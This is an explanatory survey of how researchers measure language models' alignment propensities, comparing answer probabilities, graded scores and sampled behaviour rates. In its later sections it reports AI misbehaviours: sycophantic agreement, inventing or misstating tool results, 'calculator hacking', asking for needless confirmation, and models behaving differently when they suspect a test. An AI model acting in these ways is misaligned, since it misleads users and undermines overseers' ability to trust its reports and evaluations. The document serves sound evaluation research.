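# Answer Probabilities, Graded Scores and Pass Rates in Measuring the Alignment Propensities of Language Models

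## What a propensity score measures

An alignment propensity is a language model's tendency to behave in a way that bears on safety or trust, such as flattering users, deceiving them, refusing their requests or seeking power. Developers and outside researchers measure these tendencies to compare models and to judge how a model will behave after release, and they usually summarise the result as one number. Some count the written answers that show the behaviour, some grade each answer on a scale, and others measure the probabilities that the model assigns to answers it may never produce. These methods can give quite different results for the same model.

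A capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) define the terms in roughly this way in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, and cite the European Union's code of practice for AI among the documents that now call for attention to propensities. A model that can write a convincing lie but almost never does has the capability for deception and a low propensity for it. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found the two largely unconnected, in that smarter models were not inherently safer under pressure. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) that more capability only helps with a task, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, a model whose propensity to refuse is too weak will help a poisoner,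 but if it is too strong, the model won't answer a nurse's question about overdoses.

A propensity is how likely a model is to show a given behaviour in given circumstances. Sycophancy, in the narrow sense used in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), is changing a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Deception is commonly defined as behaviour that systematically gives others false beliefs, as in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026). Refusal is declining a request. Power-seeking is going after more access, resources or control than the task needs. The definition of a propensity includes the circumstances because they affect how likely the behaviour is. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied twelve features of its test scenarios and found that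 instructions to pursue a goal were among those with the largest effect on how often models did things that humans would disapprove of.

### From prompt to text

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Aboulalaâ (2026) describes the steps in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. The network reads the prompt and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary of tens of thousands. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that every token gets a positive probability and the probabilities add up to 1. The model's output is the whole list of probabilities, and picking a token from it is a separate step.

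Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The software adds it to the prompt and runs the network again until the answer ends, so a given prompt yields one fixed answer. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can give different answers. Aboulalaâ compares this to a dart that lands anywhere on a line one unit long, where each token covers a piece as long as its probability. Greedy decoding is rare outside the laboratory, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), and sampling is closer to real use.

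Real services tend to adjust the token probabilities before sampling. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and one above 1 evens out the probabilities. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 90 to 95%.

The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text before it. This product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a combined probability of about 0.001, so the model would write that exact sentence about once in a thousand tries, even if every token were the most likely choice at its position.

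### One question, two models

Researchers often test propensities with forced-choice items, which are questions with fixed answer options, one of which shows the behaviour. The items in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pair a short scenario with one misaligned option and one aligned option. A sycophancy item might have a user say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and ask the model to answer A (yes, Sydney) or B (no, Canberra). Suppose Model 1 gives A, the sycophantic option, a probability of 0.40 and Model 2 gives it 0.02, with the remaining probability on B in both cases.

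| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sycophantic option | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Score under greedy decoding | 0 | 0 |
| Sycophantic answers in 1,000 samples | about 400 | about 20 |
| Log-odds | −0.41 | −3.89 |

Greedy decoding hides the difference between the models, because B is the more likely token for both and so both answer B every time. Sampling a thousand answers from each model reveals the difference, with about 400 sycophantic answers from Model 1 (give or take 30) and about 20 from Model 2 (give or take 9). The behaviour rate is the share of generated answers that show the behaviour, here 40% and 2%. Some studies report the remainder, 60% and 98%, as a pass rate. When the answers are sampled from one fixed prompt, the behaviour rate estimates the prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that an answer shows the behaviour. The term comes from *Forecasting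 Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which uses this probability to predict failures too rare to turn up in testing.

The log-odds in the last row are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which equals 0 at a probability of 0.5. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer them because they spread out the values near 0 and 1 that a percentage scale squeezes together. Moving from 1% to 5% increases the odds about fivefold, while moving from 50% to 54%, also four percentage points, increases them by less than a fifth. A rise from 1% to 2% is about as large on the log-odds scale as a rise from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds.

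If Model 1 were a larger model from the same family as Model 2, their probabilities would show inverse scaling, where larger models do worse on a measure, but their greedy scores would show no trend.

The sampled counts depend on the sampling settings. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so a thousand answers would contain about 308 sycophantic ones from Model 1 and most likely none from Model 2. Top-p sampling with a cut-off of 95% would leave Model 1 unchanged but remove Model 2's sycophantic option, because B alone holds 98% of the probability. The 2% applies to sampling at temperature 1 with no cut-off, and users of a real service might never see sycophantic answers at that rate.

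A score of 0.40 does not by itself prove sycophancy, because Model 1 may be unsure about Australia. If it gave Sydney 0.38 before the user said anything, the remark raised the probability by only 0.02, and the score reflects a gap in knowledge, which is a matter of capability. Yao and colleagues therefore distinguish how far a user's claim moves an answer from how firmly the model held the answer beforehand.

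### From one question to a whole test

The way researchers combine the scores from a test's hundreds of items can matter as much as the way they score each one. Suppose a model gives the sycophantic option a probability of 0.51 on every item. Its average probability is 51%, but the sycophantic option is the more likely one on 100% of items. If every probability fell to 0.49, the average would barely change, while the share of items would drop to zero. Another model might give the sycophantic option a probability of 0.99 on 51 items out of a hundred and 0.01 on the other 49. Its average and its share would both be 51%.

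The average measures how often the model would flatter someone if it sampled its answers to these items, while the share is the proportion of items on which it leans towards flattery. Both are reasonable measures, but a paper that reports "51%" or "100%" without saying which one it used has left out something important. The two can also differ in less extreme cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1. The average is two thirds. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), each probability rounds to 0 or 1, and the average becomes three quarters.

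### Three choices behind every score

Labels such as "probability-based" conflate three decisions that researchers can make separately: what to score, where to apply a threshold, and how to average over items.

The scored output may be a single token, a prepared answer or generated text. In the Sydney item it is the token A. For items like this, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, define propensity as the logit of the option that shows the trait minus the logit of the other. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the same definition. The difference is the log-odds of choosing the first option over the second, so on any single item it ranks models in the same order as the first option's probability, provided that probability is calculated over the two options alone. This condition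 matters when the model is likely to begin with another word. If A has a probability of 0.04, B has 0.06 and the remaining 0.90 is on openings such as "Well", the logit difference is −0.41, the same as if A had 0.40 and B had 0.60.

Researchers can also write out two full answers, one bad and one good, and take the log-probability margin: the log-probability of the bad answer minus that of the good one. This suits a base model, one that has only learned to predict text and has had no training as an assistant, because such a model may not take a short prompt as a question to answer at all. But the margin compares two sentences and leaves out all the others. If the bad answer has a probability of 0.0004 and the good one 0.0001, the margin favours the bad one four to one, and the model will write something else 99.95% of the time. Length interferes as well. Every extra token lowers an answer's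 log-probability, so raw scores can favour short answers, as Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*

When a model generates text, a person or another model has to judge whether the answer shows the behaviour. This is now often done by a judge model, a language model that labels or grades the answers of another. In their work on dangerous chemicals, Jones and colleagues compared three measures: the probability of one specific harmful sentence, the probability of a telltale keyword given the words before it, and the chance that a sampled answer contained the keyword anywhere. Computing the probability of the specific sentence takes a single run of the network, but the result may be a poor guide to how often the model gives useful instructions in other words. The keyword measure takes equally little compute and yields higher probabilities,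 but it corresponds to a real attack only where the attacker can write the start of the model's reply. Repeated sampling comes closest to measuring what they wanted to know, but it takes the most compute.

A threshold is the cut-off that turns a probability or a grade into a yes or a no, and it can be applied at several points. Greedy decoding on a two-option item is in effect a threshold at 0.5. Qian and colleagues describe how, in ordinary accuracy tests, a steady rise in the probability a model gives the right answer doesn't improve its score until that answer becomes the most probable one. A graded score, meaning a mark on a scale for a written answer, has a threshold once someone decides that 4 out of 5 counts as sycophantic and 3 does not. Jones and colleagues also apply a threshold to whole prompts when they calculate the share whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level.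 If every prompt in a set had an elicitation probability of 0.40, that share would be zero with a threshold of 0.5 and 100% with a threshold of 0.3.

Which model looks worse can depend on how the scores are averaged. Suppose one model gives the bad option a probability of 0.30 on each of two items, and another gives it 0.70 on one and 0.01 on the other. The second model has the higher average probability (0.355 against 0.30) but the lower average log-odds (−1.87 against −0.85). The average also depends on the mix of items. If a model gives the bad option a probability of 0.10 on 900 questions about poems and 0.90 on 100 about medicine, the plain average is 0.18, but weighting the two topics equally gives 0.50. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise propensity tests for reducing behaviour to a single statistic that depends on this mix.

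Sometimes the rule for combining attempts is part of the definition of the behaviour. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses exam questions whose answers a model demonstrably knows, and reports the share of questions on which at least one stated wrong opinion changes the model's answer. If a question has three wrong options and each would independently change the answer 10% of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 27%.

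These choices can affect results. When Qian and colleagues compared six Norwegian models, two defensible set-ups ranked them in largely opposite orders. The tests measured ability, not propensity, and the set-ups differed in five respects, including what they scored, whether they used a threshold and how they averaged, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one of them.

A single answer either flatters the user or does not, but the share of flattering answers over many samples is continuous for practical purposes. Among a thousand answers it can take 1,001 values, and it approaches the underlying probability as the number of samples grows. On the Sydney item, where the whole answer is one token, counting samples at temperature 1 measures the same quantity as reading the token's probability, and reading it removes the sampling noise, as Miller points out. Once the model writes a paragraph,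 or reasons before it answers, the probability of a token or a prepared sentence is no longer the probability of the behaviour, so the dispute is about what to measure as well as how finely to measure it.

Researchers who score answer probabilities, as Tan and colleagues do, hold that a model's leaning towards a fixed answer is worth measuring even when the model never writes that answer. Others measure a propensity by how often the behaviour appears in the model's output. Järviniemi and colleagues use more than 600,000 judged samples of this kind, but they focus on how the rate changes with the circumstances, which they take as better evidence of a model's underlying tendencies than the absolute rate. The argument for grading answers on a scale is that an answer can flatter a little or a lot. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), for example, uses a judge model to score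 sycophancy from 1 to 5.

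## The case for scoring answer probabilities

The main argument for scoring probabilities comes from a dispute about capabilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. If such abilities were common, a dangerous one could appear without warning in the next model a company trained. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of the reported jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers. The case for measuring propensities by probabilities uses the same argument, along with others about noise and cost.

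### Thresholds hide gradual change

As the models in a family get larger, their average error in predicting the next token tends to fall smoothly, a pattern known as a scaling law, so the probability they give to the right token rises smoothly too. Suppose a task requires ten right tokens in a row and gives no partial credit. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

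| Probability of each right token | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that all ten are right | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Expected number of wrong tokens | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |

The all-or-nothing score would stay nearly flat as model size increased and then climb steeply, although the models improved steadily throughout. The expected number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the error on each token, without a sudden change. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that real tokens are not independent and use the formula as an approximation.

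Scores on multiple-choice tests can jump even when the answer is a single token, because the usual grade goes from 0 to 1 only when the correct option becomes the most probable one.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, the models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly on the longer answers. When the researchers instead counted the edits needed to correct each answer, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. In BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the abilities on an earlier list of emergent ones appeared under just two scores, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, though that figure is less striking if most tasks use those two scores anyway. Google's LaMDA models had jumped on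 some tasks under the multiple-choice grade, but the jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which for a two-option question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option.

Of these tests, only the LaMDA one used answer probabilities. The arithmetic test rescored written answers, so it supports partial credit as much as it supports reading probabilities.

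A cut-off has the same effect when the probability is that of a bad behaviour. Suppose six models of increasing size answer one two-option sycophancy question, and the probability of the sycophantic option rises as follows.

| Model | Probability of the sycophantic option | Log-odds | Score under greedy decoding | Expected sycophantic answers in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 0.02 | −3.89 | 0 | 20 |
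| 2 | 0.05 | −2.94 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.13 | −1.90 | 0 | 130 |
| 4 | 0.28 | −0.94 | 0 | 280 |
| 5 | 0.49 | −0.04 | 0 | 490 |
| 6 (largest) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1 | 700 |

The log-odds rise by about one at each step. Over the first five models, the probability climbs from 0.02 to 0.49 while the greedy score stays at 0. The greedy score then jumps to 1 for the sixth model. A developer who had tested the first five with greedy decoding would have reported no sycophancy and no trend, and would have been surprised by the sixth.

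On a test with many different questions, the share of sycophantic answers usually rises gradually rather than jumping, because the probabilities cross 0.5 at different model sizes. But if every probability stays below 0.5, as one would expect for a behaviour that developers have trained against, the share stays at zero even when the probabilities change.

The last column shows that sampling would have caught the trend as well. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about test data. When they generated more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model scored above chance, even under the all-or-nothing score. Weak models had looked incapable because the samples were small. They compare this to tossing a coin F times, which lets you measure the chance of heads only to the nearest 1/F. For the smallest model in the table, there is a 36% chance that fifty sampled answers would include no sycophantic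 ones. Measuring the 2% to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 answers to this single question, while reading the probability once gives the exact figure.

A threshold also affects studies that count how often a user's remark changes a model's answer. Yao and colleagues call such a change a flip. They also measure the push, which is how much the remark reduces the log-odds lead of the model's own answer over the one the user suggests. A flip to the user's answer requires a push at least as large as the original lead. Suppose the remark reduces one model's lead of 4 by 3 and another model's lead of 1 by 1.5. Only the second model flips, so a flip count makes it look more sycophantic, although the remark moved the first model twice as far. Further training tends to make models firmer in their answers, so an assistant might flip less often than the base model it was made from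 and still give the user's opinion just as much weight.

Researchers can also score probabilities and then apply a threshold to them. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) compares two prepared replies to each prompt, one sycophantic and one not, by their average log-probability per token. The stated reason for using prepared replies is that models often write broken or invented text in languages with little training data, which makes their own replies hard to judge. This is a good reason, but the study's final score is the share of prompts on which the sycophantic reply has the higher average. The score would therefore stay the same if the sycophantic reply became more likely relative to the other on every prompt but still had the lower average.

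The argument about cut-offs applies fully to propensities as well as capabilities, since it is only arithmetic. The argument about smooth improvement is less secure. Scaling laws describe how well models predict text, and they don't imply that a tendency to flatter will rise or fall steadily with size. That tendency could change direction, or change abruptly when a company alters its training. A probability would record such a change more finely than a greedy score would, but it would not make the change gradual. Whether smoother scores help to predict the propensities of larger models therefore has to be tested.

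Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that some abilities may really appear abruptly, and that people's own judgements of quality might have thresholds. Later reviews have mostly kept both the argument and these limits. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but that other discontinuities persist, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still says the mirage "might" be the explanation. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats a continuous score as one of several checks to make before calling a jump real, along with separating easy questions from hard ones and varying the prompts. Havlík (2025) disagrees in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, holding that arguments over metrics miss the nature of emergence, which he locates in the complex dynamics of the networks themselves. Even if he is right,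 that doesn't refute the point about cut-offs.

### Reading a probability removes sampling noise

The argument about noise comes from Miller's 2024 paper, which applies ordinary statistics to language model tests. A test score can vary with the choice of questions, and also between runs, because the model might answer the same questions differently. Reading probabilities eliminates the variation between runs.

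Let x be the probability that the model shows the behaviour on a given question. A sampled answer scores 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise, so the variance of repeated answers to that question is x(1 − x). By the law of total variance, a standard result, the variance of a single score on a randomly chosen question is

variance of x between questions + average of x(1 − x) within questions.

Dividing this by the number of questions gives the variance of the test's overall average.

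Miller works through a case in which x, the probability that a sampled answer scores 1 rather than 0, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The average of x is then 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3. The variance between questions is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Recording x itself instead of a sampled 0 or 1 removes the variance within questions, which cuts the total by two thirds, to 1/12. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error falls from 1.6 percentage points to 0.9. Reaching the same standard error with one sampled answer per question would take 3,000 questions.

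Sampling each question K times and averaging the results divides only the second part of the variance by K. In the same example, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half and six by five ninths, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also calculates the smallest difference between two models that a test of 198 questions can reliably detect, assuming that their scores are moderately correlated. This is about 13 percentage points with one answer per question from each model and about 7.5 with ten. By the same formula, reading the probabilities would bring it to about 6.6, so ten answers per question give most of the benefit in this case.

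Sampling can be much less efficient for rare behaviours. Suppose a model's probability of some behaviour is spread evenly between 0 and 0.04 across the questions, with an average of 2%. The variance between questions is then about 0.00013 and the variance within them about 0.0195, so reading the probabilities removes more than 99% of the total variance. It would take 146 answers per question to reduce the sampling noise to the level of the noise from the choice of questions. But the same 2% average could come from a model that always misbehaves on one question in fifty and never on the others. Sampling would then add no noise, so reading the probabilities would not reduce the variance.

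Greedy decoding also removes the sampling noise, but it can increase the variance between questions. In Miller's example, it rounds half of the probabilities down to 0 and the other half up to 1, which raises that variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then the same as with one sampled answer per question, so Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the two parts using millions of answers from many models. When two models are compared on the same test, the noise from sampling is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, at least at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On one coding test, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 made the choice of questions the larger source but left the total about the same, much as one would expect from Miller's example. In a comparison between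 two training runs on a software-repair test, the standard error from the questions was only about a sixth of the standard error from sampling. Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per question would shrink the total error to about a quarter, but this requires generating 36 times as much text. All of these tests measured whether answers were correct, so the balance may differ for propensities.

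Scores also vary from one saved version of a model to the next during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) divides the spread of scores between different models by this variation to get a signal-to-noise ratio. The paper replaces the usual scores, such as accuracy, with the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. For models with about a billion parameters, this raised the ratio for the average of 30 tests from 10.0 to 31.5. The gains were especially large on tasks that such small models mostly fail, and on one set of programming problems the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8. A rare propensity resembles those tasks because its ordinary score is also close to zero, which leaves little room to show a difference. However, these were capability tests with a known right answer, whereas a prepared sycophantic reply is only one of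 many ways to be sycophantic.

Miller's result holds only for tests without written reasoning, in which the model gives its answer in its first token. Yao and colleagues checked this for their lettered questions by letting the models continue writing. The letter each model wrote matched the most probable one at least 98.5% of the time, except for two base models that sometimes wrote no letter.

When a model reasons before answering, its answer depends on text that doesn't exist yet when the prompt ends. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from a reasoning model's internal activity whether it would agree with the user's mistake. At the end of the prompt, they were right 55 to 68% of the time, not far above chance. Their accuracy was 8 to 18 percentage points higher at the end of the sentence that the study identifies as the anchor of the sycophantic answer. An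 answer probability taken before the reasoning would therefore be a poor substitute for the behaviour rate, and Miller recommends repeated sampling for such tests.

### Cost and gradients

A model needs about 300 forward passes (runs of the network) to write a 300-token answer, but only one to score an answer that a researcher has already written, because it can process every position at once. The amount of arithmetic per answer is roughly similar, but the single pass is much faster. The larger saving comes from needing fewer answers. Estimating a behaviour rate from 100 sampled answers of that length requires generating 30,000 tokens, all of which a judge model then has to read.

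With a forced-choice question, the saving depends on access to the model. Researchers who run the model on their own computers can compute the probabilities once and draw a thousand letters from them with almost no further computation, though they would have little reason to. A commercial service that returns only text doesn't provide the probabilities, so drawing a thousand letters takes a thousand requests.

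Measurements that take little compute make larger experiments practical. Yao and colleagues tested 13 models on four sets of questions, and varied who made the wrong suggestion, how reliable that person was and how strongly they put it. They used multiple-choice questions partly because free-form answers would have needed a judge model, which "adds a second model's behavior to the measurement". Judges can also introduce thresholds. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) used a judge that was supposed to mark answers from 0 to 100, with marks below 30 counting as misaligned. The judge gave only about ten different marks, so the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular mark.

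Researchers can also differentiate probabilities with respect to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output and that training adjusts in small steps. For any score that varies smoothly with the weights, the gradient gives the rate at which the score changes as each weight changes. Researchers can predict a training step's effect on the score by multiplying each rate by the step's change to that weight and adding the results. For example, if a log-probability margin has rates of change of 0.5 and −2 with respect to two weights, and a step changes those weights by 0.01 and −0.02, the margin should rise by about 0.005 + 0.04 = 0.045. The same calculation works for real models, which have billions of weights, and lets researchers work out which training step or example made a behaviour more likely.

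A count of judged answers has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights normally leaves every sampled answer, and so the count, unchanged. The underlying behaviour rate does vary smoothly, and one can estimate its gradient from samples by weighting the gradient of each answer's log-probability by the judge's verdict, much as reinforcement learning does. But this estimate is noisy without many samples, still requires access to the model's probabilities, and is zero if no sampled answer shows the behaviour. For rare behaviours, a useful gradient is the advantage of scoring answer probabilities that sampling is least able to match.

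Nadaf gives differentiability as one reason for relying on a log-probability margin. Nadaf also used the margin to measure the effect of the first training step, and that effect predicted how the margin would move over the next few hundred steps.

Probabilities can help track the effects of training even without gradients. *GradShield* (2026) measures refusal by subtracting the logit of "Sure" from the logit of "I" at the start of a reply to a harmful request, since safety-trained models typically begin refusals with "I". Before any harmful fine-tuning, "I" was the most likely first token every time for two of the three models tested. The score is crude, because "I" can also begin "I'd be happy to help", but for one Llama model it dropped sharply after training on a single harmful example and stayed fairly stable after training on a harmless one.

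The same sensitivity helps in comparing ways to change a model's behaviour. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy by adding fixed vectors to a model's internal activity. Their main measure was the log-probability of the answer that matched the user's opinion minus that of the other answer, and they also reported the ordinary sycophancy rate. They had to show every question with its options in both orders because one of the two models, Gemma 2 27B, had a 93% bias towards option A, which could have hidden the vectors' effect. Vectors for sceptical roles, such as a judge or a devil's advocate, lowered the log-probability measure 68% as much as a purpose-built vector did on Gemma, and 98% as much on the other model, Qwen 3 32B. In one example, the altered Gemma wrote that it "must respectfully disagree" with a user whose views the original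 had endorsed, but its choice between A and B stayed the same.

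## The case for counting what the model writes

People who use a language model see its text, not its probabilities. A flattering answer can mislead them only if the model gives it, and instructions for making a poison can do harm only if the model writes them. Researchers who count answers therefore treat the behaviour rate as the quantity that matters, and value other scores only as far as they predict it.

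Developers also need to know how often a behaviour occurs when they decide whether to release a model. Suppose a service gives ten million answers a day. A behaviour that appears in 2 out of 100,000 answers would occur 200 times a day, and one that appears in 35 out of 100,000 would occur 3,500 times. A developer might accept the first but delay the release over the second. A log-probability margin can show that one model leans further towards a bad answer than another, but a developer cannot use it to estimate the number of affected users without also counting answers.

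### Greedy decoding understates risk

A count reflects what users get only if the answers are sampled. Greedy decoding can hide a behaviour whose probability is below a half, as with the question about Sydney. It can also overstate a behaviour: if a model complied with a harmful request 60% of the time and its first token determined whether it complied, its measured compliance rate under greedy decoding would be 100%. But developers train against harmful behaviours, which tends to push their probabilities below a half, so understatement is the more common error.

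Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured the gap between greedy and sampled answers on three small open models (Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B). They took 100 harmful requests from a public test set, drew 1,024 answers to each, and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each answer was toxic. On the one request they plot in detail, the average score of the sampled answers was well above the greedy answer's score for all three models. Over the whole set, sampling showed that none of the models was safe, although greedy decoding generally made them look safe.

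If S of n sampled answers to a query are bad, a standard formula, the Clopper-Pearson bound, gives an upper limit on the true probability of a bad answer at any chosen confidence level. If none of 1,024 answers are bad, the 95% limit is 0.29%, so a rate of about three bad answers per thousand is still possible. A similar limit works for graded scores, but it is looser. With 1,024 answers, it adds 3.8 percentage points to the observed share of answers above a chosen grade. Both limits apply only to the query tested, and the model might do much worse on a slightly different wording.

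The same team examined unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Under greedy decoding, a Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter appeared to have done so. But sampling recovered correct answers, and for 38% of the questions the upper limit on the probability of a correct answer exceeded 10%. Greedy decoding did better on a second test, about invented authors. For two unlearning methods, the average score of the sampled answers matched the greedy score, but individual answers varied widely, and some revealed much more than the average.

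A small probability of a bad answer matters when a model is used many times. If each answer is bad with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one bad answer among k is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Probability of a bad answer (q) | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
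| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The right q for the formula depends on whether the attempts repeat one prompt or use different ones. If a model fails 1% of the time on every prompt, someone who asks for 100 answers to one prompt has a 63% chance of getting at least one bad answer. If the model instead always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest, someone who asks for 100 answers to one randomly chosen prompt has only a 1% chance. If 100 users each send a different random prompt, the chance that at least one gets a bad answer is 63% in both cases.

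Even greedy decoding may give different answers to the same prompt on a commercial service. Chips round their results, so a sum can change with the order of addition, and that order can depend on which other users' requests the chips are processing. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe in which "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A rounding difference can swap the two, and the rest of the text may then diverge. The paper cites tests in which accuracy at temperature 0 varied by double-digit percentages between nominally identical runs.

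### Forecasting the rate in real use

The rate depends on the prompts as well as on how the answers are generated, and safety testers usually pick prompts that are likely to provoke failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI instead started from ordinary ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, stripped of identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next answer. A judge model then labelled the answer yes or no for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, help with violent crime and invented tool results. The share of answers labelled yes was the forecast. After the release, the researchers ran the same judge on real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

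They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They made the forecasts for the first three releases in retrospect. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although the model was already in use by then. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

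| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 pairs of a behaviour and a release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some behaviours are far more common than others in every model. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the actual rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates. By this measure, assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have done almost as well as the forecasts.

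Predicting which way a rate will move is a harder test. The researchers compared forecasts from their simulation with forecasts from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. For disallowed content whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all the tracked behaviours, the simulation was right 84% of the time. When smaller changes in disallowed content are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

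In the first comparison, three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the score stayed at zero while the rate in real use changed by factors of between 2.5 and 18. A count can therefore miss a trend, as a greedy score can, if the prompts never produce the behaviour. The rates on challenging prompts are also a poor guide to what ordinary users see. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of the prompts about hate, but in real use the judge found hateful content in 38 answers per 100,000.

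Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it came closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Those 11 included 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and 3 of the other 9. Splitting the results this way makes the simulation look better than it is, because an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours whose rates changed, and nobody knows in advance which those will be.

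The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance can't explain the gap, because 200,000 conversations, roughly the number sampled from GPT-5.2's deployment, would contain about 70 cases at the observed rate and only three or four at the forecast rate.

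Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the real service. They did this by taking prompts from GPT-5.4's own deployment and having it answer them in the test set-up, which removed any difference in the prompts. They calculate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the test set-up had copied the real service perfectly. They have since corrected what they suspect was the main cause, a difference in how the two systems generated answers. Tools remain a problem, because an answer may depend on files or websites that have changed since the original conversation. In a separate experiment on coding work, they had another model imitate the tools' replies, with access to the original conversation and code. A GPT-5.4 judge could then no longer tell real transcripts from simulated ones.

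Reading whole answers can also reveal a behaviour that no one has thought to test for, which a score based on prepared answers can't do because someone has to write an answer showing the behaviour first. Nobody was tracking calculator hacking when it first appeared with GPT-5.1, but the researchers found that an automated review of simulated answers would have caught it before that release.

Models are also less likely to take ordinary conversations for tests, which is an advantage because they might behave differently if they suspect a test. When asked whether transcripts came from a test, GPT-5.2 answered yes for at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests, but for only 5.4% of real conversations. The figure for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones.

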